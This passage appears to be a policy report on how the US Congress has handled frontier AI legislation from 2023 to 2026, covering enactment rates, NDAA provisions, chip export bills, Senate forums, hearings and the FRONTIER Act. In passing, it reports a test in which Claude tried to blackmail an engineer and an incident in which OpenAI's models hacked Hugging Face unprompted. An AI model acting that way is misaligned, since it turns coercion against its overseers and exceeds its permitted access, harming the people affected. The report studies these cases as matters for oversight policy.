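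Krehbiel's model also leaves out party strategy. According to LegBranch's *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, senators filibuster to kill a bill, to force changes to it, or to delay it until they get a vote on something else. In the late 1990s, Senate Democrats filibustered repeatedly to get the Senate to take up campaign finance reform. A frontier AI bill could likewise stall because of a dispute about another subject.

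### How often bills become law

Very few bills on any subject become law. The figures for Congress below come from *US Congress Legislature* by LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, and the state figures come from MultiState.

| Legislature and subject | Period | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, all subjects | 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% |
| Congress, all subjects | January 2025 to June 2026 | 16,767 | 101 | 0.6% |
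| States, AI | 2024 | 635 | 99 | 15.6% |
| States, AI | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |

The 0.6 percent for the current Congress will rise because Congress passes many of its laws late in the two-year term. Previous Congresses since 2003 nearly doubled their totals after this point, according to Legis1.

As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If members introduced at least as many AI bills in 2025–26 as in 2024, at most 1 percent became law. AI bills therefore seem to fail about as often as other bills, which doesn't suggest that Congress finds AI unusually hard. The difference between Congress and the states is much larger.

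These percentages understate how much Congress passes, because sponsors often introduce the same bill in both chambers. The TAKE IT DOWN Act was both H.R. 633 and S. 146, so it counts as two introductions and one law. Members also add bills to larger ones, and a bill that passes this way counts as a failure in the totals.

Lawmaking has slowed by other measures too. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reports that Congress passed an average of about 828 laws per two-year term in the 1950s and 355 across five recent terms. Laws grew longer over the same decades, and the total number of pages did not fall much until 2023. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reports that the 2023–24 Congress then passed the fewest laws since at least the 1980s. News From The States argues that bundling bills into larger packages doesn't fully explain the low number.

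The size of individual laws still matters for judging a year's work. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws for the 2025 session, including a two-page act on job training for veterans. The same session produced a 1,259-page defense bill. The Fulcrum adds that the year's budget law avoided the filibuster, and that the senators who voted for it represented only 44 percent of the population. Congress can make large changes by narrow margins when its rules allow a simple majority.

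A better base rate would count issues instead of bills. In *Polarized We Govern?*, Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution calculated one for each Congress from 1947 to 2012. She listed the issues discussed in *The New York Times*' unsigned editorials and treated an issue as salient if it appeared in four or more, whether or not the editorials called for action. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to check whether Congress and the President had acted, as Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock* explains. Gridlock had risen steadily for half a century, and by the end of the period it affected 75 percent of salient issues.

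On this measure Congress deals with about one major issue in four, so the 1 percent rate for individual bills greatly understates an issue's chance of getting a law. Suppose frontier AI was a salient issue in both Congresses since 2023 and had a 75 percent chance of failing each time. Even with these ordinary prospects, it would have about a 56 percent chance of failing both times (0.75 × 0.75), so the lack of a frontier AI law so far is only weak evidence that AI is a special case.

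Binder's figures stop in 2012, and whether Congress is gridlocked on AI also depends on how broadly one defines the issue. Someone who used her method and listed "artificial intelligence" as a single issue might conclude that Congress had acted on it.

### The AI laws that passed

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. Almost every member wanted to move the law in the same direction, so no pivotal member had reason to block it.

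Congress has legislated much more on AI through the NDAA. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. Databases of AI laws can understate this. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts each law once, however many AI provisions it contains, so the whole NDAA adds no more to the total than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does.

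Section 1535 is the provision closest to the scenarios' subject. It orders the Defense Department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee.

The committee must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027, forecasting where advanced AI is going, analyzing how it would affect military operations, assessing what adversaries are doing and proposing a policy for governing the technology. The committee closes at the end of 2027.

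This provision counts against the claim in *AI 2027* that Congress is "too out of the loop". Eight months after the scenario came out, Congress had ordered the military to plan for the kind of AI the scenario describes. The report would arrive just before February 2027, when the passage dismissing Congress is set.

But the committee has little power. It writes a report, whereas the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* decides whether a company may keep using its most powerful model. Section 1535 gives the real committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. The department had to set it up by April 1, 2026. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the defense secretary asking for a briefing on the plans. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign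 that the department had set up the committee, although the law doesn't require an announcement.

Other provisions have more practical force. Section 1513 requires the department to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to its contractors, covering threats such as insiders and poisoned training data. A frontier developer that sells to the Pentagon could have to change how it protects its models. Section 1061 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. It adds to reporting rules that Congress passed in each of the two previous NDAAs.

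Section 1533 supports the complaint about speed. It sets a deadline of June 2027 for a common method of assessing the AI models that the department uses, and gives the department until January 2028, two years after the law passed, to assess its major systems. In *AI 2027*, the crisis, from the first secret model to the vote on Agent-4, ends before those assessments are due.

The mandatory assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users in the department and exclude any it uses solely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

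Measures in a draft of the NDAA can be dropped before the bill becomes law. In 2025, negotiators removed preemption and the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia had lobbied against the act with the White House's support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). MeriTalk reported that the final text also left out renewals of several unrelated programs, including cybersecurity grants for state and local governments.

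### Chip export controls in the fiscal 2027 NDAA

A year later three stricter chip bills were close to passing. Faisal describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
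- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips that leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support. In July 2026 senators put them in a package of amendments to the Senate's NDAA, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). To get that far, supporters had already shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. In the same week Democrats voted against starting debate on the whole bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, not because of the chip measures.

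In November a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the bills new momentum, but the administration still saw no need for them. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. They had not released the final text as of December 4, so the measures were not law.

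The President may have to accept chip rules that his administration doesn't want. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything in the bill. In terms of Krehbiel's model, attaching the rules to the NDAA means the President has to choose between a defense bill with the rules and no defense bill, rather than between the rules and current law. Supporters may therefore not need the 67 senators required to override a veto.

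Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His estimate is better treated as an informed guess than a forecast, because he gave it before the final text was out and his group campaigns on AI safety.

### Narrow laws and general ones

Congress's record here is better described as passing narrow AI laws but not general ones than as gridlock. To make that claim testable, "general" needs a definition that doesn't depend on which laws passed. In this report, a general law is one that sets rules for how frontier developers build, test or release their models, whoever the customer is. Congress has passed no such law since 2023. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers one harmful use, and the AI provisions of the NDAA cover one department and its suppliers.

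The chip bills are narrow by this definition, though they could have large economic effects. They restrict what companies can sell to China but don't limit what American developers can train.

A narrow bill can still fail, as the GAIN AI Act did in 2025, while the broader chip package was on the verge of passing in 2026. The successful measures either had almost no opponents, as with fake intimate images, or were part of a bill that Congress felt it had to pass. Most of them also burdened people or institutions with few defenders in Congress, such as anonymous abusers and Chinese chip buyers, whereas a frontier AI law would burden some of the richest companies in the United States. Two enacted laws and one pending package are too few to show which of these factors matters most.

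*AI 2027* leaves out the annual defense authorization act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a realistic version of the story would include one in December 2026 and another in December 2027. Members who wanted to act on AI would try to attach measures to both. The first would come too early to address the October 2027 leak. The second would come about two months after the Oversight Committee's vote on Agent-4, and if it resembled the fiscal 2026 law, it would give the Pentagon another year or more to comply.

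## Hearings and forums that produced no law

Congress had held more than 50 hearings on AI by May 2024, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), so a scenario can plausibly include one. The assumption that needs testing is that no binding rule follows after Congress gathers information in public.

A forecast of hearings without a law is correct if a committee takes testimony on how companies build, test or release frontier AI and that two-year Congress ends without passing a general law on the subject. This was true of the 2023–24 Congress. It will be true of the current one unless it passes such a law before January 3, 2027.

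Members of Congress may hold a hearing to prepare legislation, by asking witnesses about a bill or collecting ideas for one. They may also use a hearing as a substitute for legislation, voicing concern on camera and then taking up no bill. Or they may want to punish a company by making its chief executive answer for its conduct. This can work without a law, because bad publicity may be enough to change what the company does.

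Hearings that prepare for legislation look the same at first as hearings that take its place, and only what later happens to a bill shows which is which. A recent hearing with no result is therefore weak evidence for the scenarios. Following particular proposals from testimony to bill text is more useful.

### Sam Altman's testimony, May 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Blumenthal opened by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senators asked about the technology's abilities, its effects on jobs and elections, and the rules Altman would want. He suggested a new agency to license the most capable models, along with safety standards and outside audits. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican,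 asked whether Altman might run such an agency, and Altman declined, saying he loved his current job.

The law firm Mintz (2023) reports that by September, Blumenthal and Hawley had announced a framework for AI legislation, which they explained at another hearing. Its main proposal was a licensing system run by an independent body, close to Altman's suggestion. In this case a hearing did prepare legislation, since the senators who heard the idea wrote it down within four months. But the framework is only an outline of a bill, and Congress has not enacted a bill based on it.

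### Nine forums in three months

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. Members ask questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated issues. In a June 2023 speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he warned that AI would have become something new by the time Congress acted through such hearings. He proposed a series of "AI Insight Forums", where experts who disagreed would debate around one table and do years of work in months. Committees would still hold hearings and write the laws.

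Schumer hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recorded who came and what they discussed.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Some of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Opening session | 22 | Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg |
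| October 24 | Innovation | 21 | Investor Marc Andreessen; Max Tegmark, who helped write a letter urging a pause in AI development |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 | Representatives of five labor unions |
| November 1 | High-impact uses | 16 | The head of the facial recognition firm Clearview AI |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 | Michigan's secretary of state; Meta and Google |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | Mozilla; the trial lawyers' association |
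| November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 | The actors' union; the film studios' association |
| December 6 | Extreme risks | 17 | AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; OpenAI and Anthropic |
| December 6 | National security | 21 | Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt; the defense contractor Palantir |

The forums had 165 guests in total, the same figure Fortune (2023) gave, though this counts a couple of people twice because they attended two forums. Industry was the largest group, with 44 of the first 108 guests. It dominated the opening session and the one on national security, where technology and defense companies outnumbered the two civil liberties groups and one union.

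More than 65 senators came to the opening session. The session on extreme risks, the forum closest to the subject of *AI 2027*, drew about six. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, although many congressional staff attended.

Schumer began that session by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to estimate "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence leads to catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, gave a figure of at least 10 percent. Several others said zero, and Russell observed that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI. He also objected to the question, because the risk depends on what governments and companies decide to do.

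Almost four years before the leak in *AI 2027*, the Senate majority leader asked scientists and AI companies about the end of the world, which weakens the story's claim that Congress is "too out of the loop". But a senator who heard that discussion would still not know what an unreleased model could do.

### Closed doors

The forums don't strictly fit the assumption, because Congress did not gather the information in public. The four hosts kept reporters out, and only they could ask questions, according to MeriTalk. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to both rules. Hawley refused to attend and called the opening session "a giant cocktail party" for big technology companies, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

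Guests at the November session on high-impact uses said the private format let people speak more freely than at a hearing. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, couldn't see why the hosts had excluded the public, but she found the opening session helpful. She told Axios (2023) that the input was speeding up her committee's work.

The forums left a thinner public record than hearings do, consisting of written statements and whatever attendees chose to tell reporters. When a chief executive supports regulation at a hearing, members can quote the transcript if the company later lobbies against a bill.

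### What the participants agreed on

At the opening session, Schumer asked whether the government had a role in regulating AI. Every guest raised a hand, but some wanted a new agency and others preferred to rely on existing ones. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, planned to argue against licensing because it would favor large companies, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate* (2023). Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate four months earlier, so guests who raised their hands held opposite views on the main proposal then before Congress.

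In terms of Krehbiel's model, the guests agreed that current law should change but not on what the new law should be. Later sessions followed the same pattern. At the November 8 session on privacy, most guests wanted any AI law to include privacy rules but disagreed on the details. Actors and film studios both accepted that Congress could consider protecting people from digital copies of themselves, but the studios wanted stronger free-speech exceptions before they would support a draft bill. Young said in late November that he had expected more disagreement about the government's role.

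The hosts kept promising legislation. On November 29 Schumer said it would take "months, not days, not years". A week later, after the last two sessions, Rounds said the group was considering five or six bills but wouldn't name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

### The May 2024 roadmap

On May 15, 2024, the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a 31-page "roadmap" titled *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Apart from a large spending target, it consists mostly of requests that committees "consider", "explore" or "develop" something.

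The passages on frontier AI are cautious and cover only work that had to be done before anyone could write a bill. The four senators encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and to favor rules based on what a model can do. They also wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and dangerous it was, and design a policy based on those estimates.

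In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer told the Senate that committees do the legislating and that he hoped to pass laws by the end of the year. That same day the Rules Committee was marking up three bills on AI in elections, none of which became law. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Young was already playing down the chances of a sweeping AI law.

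Schumer had proposed the forums as a faster route than hearings, but the roadmap came nearly 11 months after his speech. Blumenthal and Hawley went from a hearing to a more specific proposal in four months. Committees received the roadmap less than eight months before that Congress ended, with an election in between.

Civil society groups mostly criticized the roadmap, according to responses collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that diverted momentum into a process dominated by companies. Damon Hewitt, a civil rights lawyer who had attended the elections session, compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Krishna praised the roadmap and said IBM would help carry it out.

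The forums probably used up time and attention without stalling a law, since there is little sign that one would have passed without them. Even if the Senate had moved faster, a bill would still have had to pass the House. Kevin McCarthy, the Republican House Speaker when the forums began, had already argued against overregulation and said that AI did not need a new agency.

### Which recommendations reached a statute

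Some of the roadmap's requests resemble laws that Congress passed later.

| Recommendation in the roadmap | Closest measure by December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a law on intimate images shared without consent | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Close |
| Assess whether the Pentagon should notify Congress about autonomous weapons | Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Close, but Congress had begun adding such reporting rules before the roadmap |
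| Define artificial general intelligence, assess its risks and design a policy | Section 1535 of the same act | Partial; a Defense Department committee has to write a report |
| Support security standards for AI | Section 1513 of the same act | Partial; covers the department and its contractors |
| Study security mechanisms built into advanced chips | Chip Security Act, in negotiations over the next NDAA | Pending |
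| Decide when to require testing before a model's release | None | None |
| Pass a comprehensive federal privacy law | None | None |

The forums didn't necessarily cause a law just because they covered the same subject. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the best case for a connection. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, attended sessions on three of the forum days and introduced the bill with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, about a month after the roadmap came out. But teenage victims of fake images and their parents were also campaigning for the bill, and it had almost no opponents, so it probably didn't need nine forums to build agreement.

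Some items on the roadmap became law, but the laws that passed are all narrow, in the sense used in the previous chapter. The recommendation most relevant to frontier developers, on testing before release, has not produced a federal requirement. The assumption therefore holds for general laws.

### June 2025: loss of control

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI. Most of it was about China, but the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a film clip of a machine army and said it showed what could happen if AI escaped human control. He said that nobody should release such AI, American or Chinese, until it is known to be safe (official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

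Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified that countries were racing each other for commercial and military advantage while humanity as a whole was racing to prepare for superintelligence in time. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test models for loss-of-control risks and potential use as weapons, and to consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

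*Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, went through the session member by member. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that safety testing could catch such behavior, and Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt much better. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that would soon do their own research. Clark also told the committee that AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

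The session also supported Schumer's complaint about five-minute questioning. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Beall what an international agreement on AI should contain, but time ran out just as Beall began to discuss superintelligence. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, raised superintelligence at the end of her time, too late for any witness to respond.

Members linked three bills to the hearing:

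- John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, promoted his Chip Security Act. He had introduced it before the hearing, so the testimony did not inspire it. It is now part of the NDAA chip package.
- Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act that day, to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. It grew out of the committee's earlier investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The fiscal 2026 NDAA included a narrower ban, which covers DeepSeek's models at the Defense Department.
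- Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values and to follow the laws that apply to people. It has not become law.

The bills aimed at China advanced, but the bill that would have bound American developers did not. The select committee held the most serious public discussion of losing control of AI that Congress had yet held, but it could not mark up or advance any of these bills itself because the House had given it power only to investigate, not to approve legislation.

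Testimony can still have an effect elsewhere. In September 2025, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified before an Oversight subcommittee. He repeated Clark's forecast and urged the government to monitor frontier models in real time (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). In December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up its steering committee on artificial general intelligence. The timing is consistent with hearings influencing later legislation, but no public record connects the testimony to the text of that provision, Section 1535.

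### April 2026: members predict their own failure

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, an informal discussion between members and experts. Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because it could break into computer systems, and several members were worried about the model. The news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) quotes Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who had also attended the September hearing, asking whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

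Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank and a guest at the 2023 workforce forum, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Other members asked about chatbots handling sensitive government data, pornographic deepfakes, and AI that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. Members shared a sense of alarm but worried about different things, which makes it harder to write one bill that addresses every concern.

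Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place, and imagined the house on fire ten years later. Senators had asked Altman in 2023 what the rules should be, but by 2026 Frost doubted there would be any, much as Kokotajlo and his colleagues had in their footnote.

No frontier AI law has followed the roundtable in the seven and a half months since, though that is a short time to pass one. Members also didn't use the session to examine a particular bill, so on present evidence it looks like a replacement for legislation.

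### December 2026: Jensen Huang

On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about advanced chips smuggled to China, the company's sales to a Singapore firm called Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Senators had sought Huang's advice in 2023, when he was a guest at the opening Insight Forum.

In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), both parties treat the hearing as an inquiry into wrongdoing. The chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter and warned Huang not to expect the issue to fade after a few hearings. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying and asked why the government had let him put profit ahead of national security. Others also accused him of lying about chip sales,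 according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang apologized for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The hearing led him to concede a disputed fact in public within hours.

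Scott endorsed the NDAA chip measures on the day of the hearing, but the November scandal could explain both events. House and Senate supporters had written the bills long before the hearing. At most, the timing suggests that a hearing meant to punish a company can add pressure for a bill that is already written.

### How long groundwork takes

The time it takes to pass laws on new technology varies widely. History therefore only partly supports defenders of hearings, who can argue that it is too early to call the AI hearings fruitless because such laws take years.

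Congress legislated quickly on atomic energy. After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, the Senate created a special committee under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat. The committee began hearings in November, and McMahon introduced a bill in December. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, about eight months after the first hearing, placing the technology under a civilian commission. But the government already owned that technology, and one committee could handle it. Private companies own AI, and Schumer's group noted that it doesn't fall neatly under any single committee.

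Congress has moved slowly on online privacy. Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018 about a political consulting firm's misuse of Facebook users' data. In September 2025, the head of the Consumer Technology Association was still asking the House Oversight subcommittee for a comprehensive privacy law.

Three years and seven months have passed since Altman's hearing, far longer than Congress took to pass an atomic energy law but only about half as long as the wait for a privacy law. Given this record, the AI hearings could still lead to a general law.

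In most scenarios, a law that passes "eventually" would come too late. A hearing called after the leak in *AI 2027* could hardly produce a law in time if members still had to agree on its text. The chip bills suggest that Congress can move faster when a bill is already written. Moolenaar's bill was more than a year old when the Nvidia scandal broke, and within a month the whole package was close to passing. Whether Congress could respond as quickly to a frontier AI crisis depends partly on whether its members already have a bill they can agree on.

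## Frontier AI bills that did not become law, 2023–2026

In a crisis, members of Congress would have several proposals to choose from. Since September 2023, members have produced at least ten proposals for frontier AI bills, which would put duties on the developers of the most capable models, such as testing a model before release or reporting a dangerous incident. None has passed either chamber, but more than half were outlines or drafts that no member had introduced, so Congress could not have voted on them.

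### Licensing proposals, 2023–24

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023, the licensing plan that followed Altman's testimony, fits on one page. It would require a license of companies that develop "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses like facial recognition. To keep the license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents, and the licensing body would audit companies. The framework leaves out much of what a statute would need to specify, such as how capable a model must be to count as "sophisticated" and how large the fines would be.

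In April 2024 another group of senators proposed a licensing framework for AI models. The group was Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent. Their framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they were general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering. A developer would have to notify the government about such a model, secure it against theft and get a license before releasing it. The license review would consider only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The senators listed several possible regulators, including the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency, but did not choose one.

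By December 2024, Romney and his cosponsors had chosen the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, also sponsored, would have created an office there to do this. They introduced it on December 19, with 15 days left in that Congress and in Romney's Senate career. A bill of this size had almost no chance of passing in that time, so its failure is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for it.

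### Mandatory testing, 2025

Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Its main requirement, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, was that developers above a computing threshold submit their models to an Energy Department testing program before putting them on the market. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that ignored the rule would owe at least $1 million a day.

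The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has gone no further. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had proposed that same month to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

### The Great American AI Act draft, June 2026

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 changed the policy debate, most visibly inside the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing security concerns about AI. On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

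The draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Roll Call reports that each would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and how it protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The framework would also have to cover models a company uses only internally, including the risk that one evades oversight, which is the subject of *AI 2027*. Developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and fines of up to $1 million a day.

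Most of the opposition was to the three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The preemption would have displaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, along with a California law on disclosing training data. State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal standards.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state regulation into a federal ceiling.

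Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. Critics like him wanted frontier AI regulated but preferred the existing state laws to this draft.

### The FRONTIER Act, July 2026

Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, containing the draft's rules for frontier developers. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, called seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

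The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
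| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pass a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier with access to its records at any time |

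A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

As the Foundation for American Innovation explains, an auditor certifies that a company follows its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use that standard to justify a great deal of danger. The company also hires its own verifier, as companies hire their own accountants. To address this conflict of interest,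 the bill would have Congress's audit agency report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

The bill also gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A longer order lasts 90 days, requires a written finding and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. After the hearing, the developer can go to court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation is a crime.

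The new regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds by rule. The official summary includes no power to lower them. Developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

Obernolte and Trahan also narrowed the bill's preemption of state law. States could not add duties on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but they could still legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The narrower preemption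 may last longer, however, because the official summary doesn't mention the June draft's three-year limit.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption. The group also pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's office had listed whistleblower protection among the benefits of the June draft.

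Soon afterwards, OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. A bipartisan group responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models to the act and hold a markup in September.

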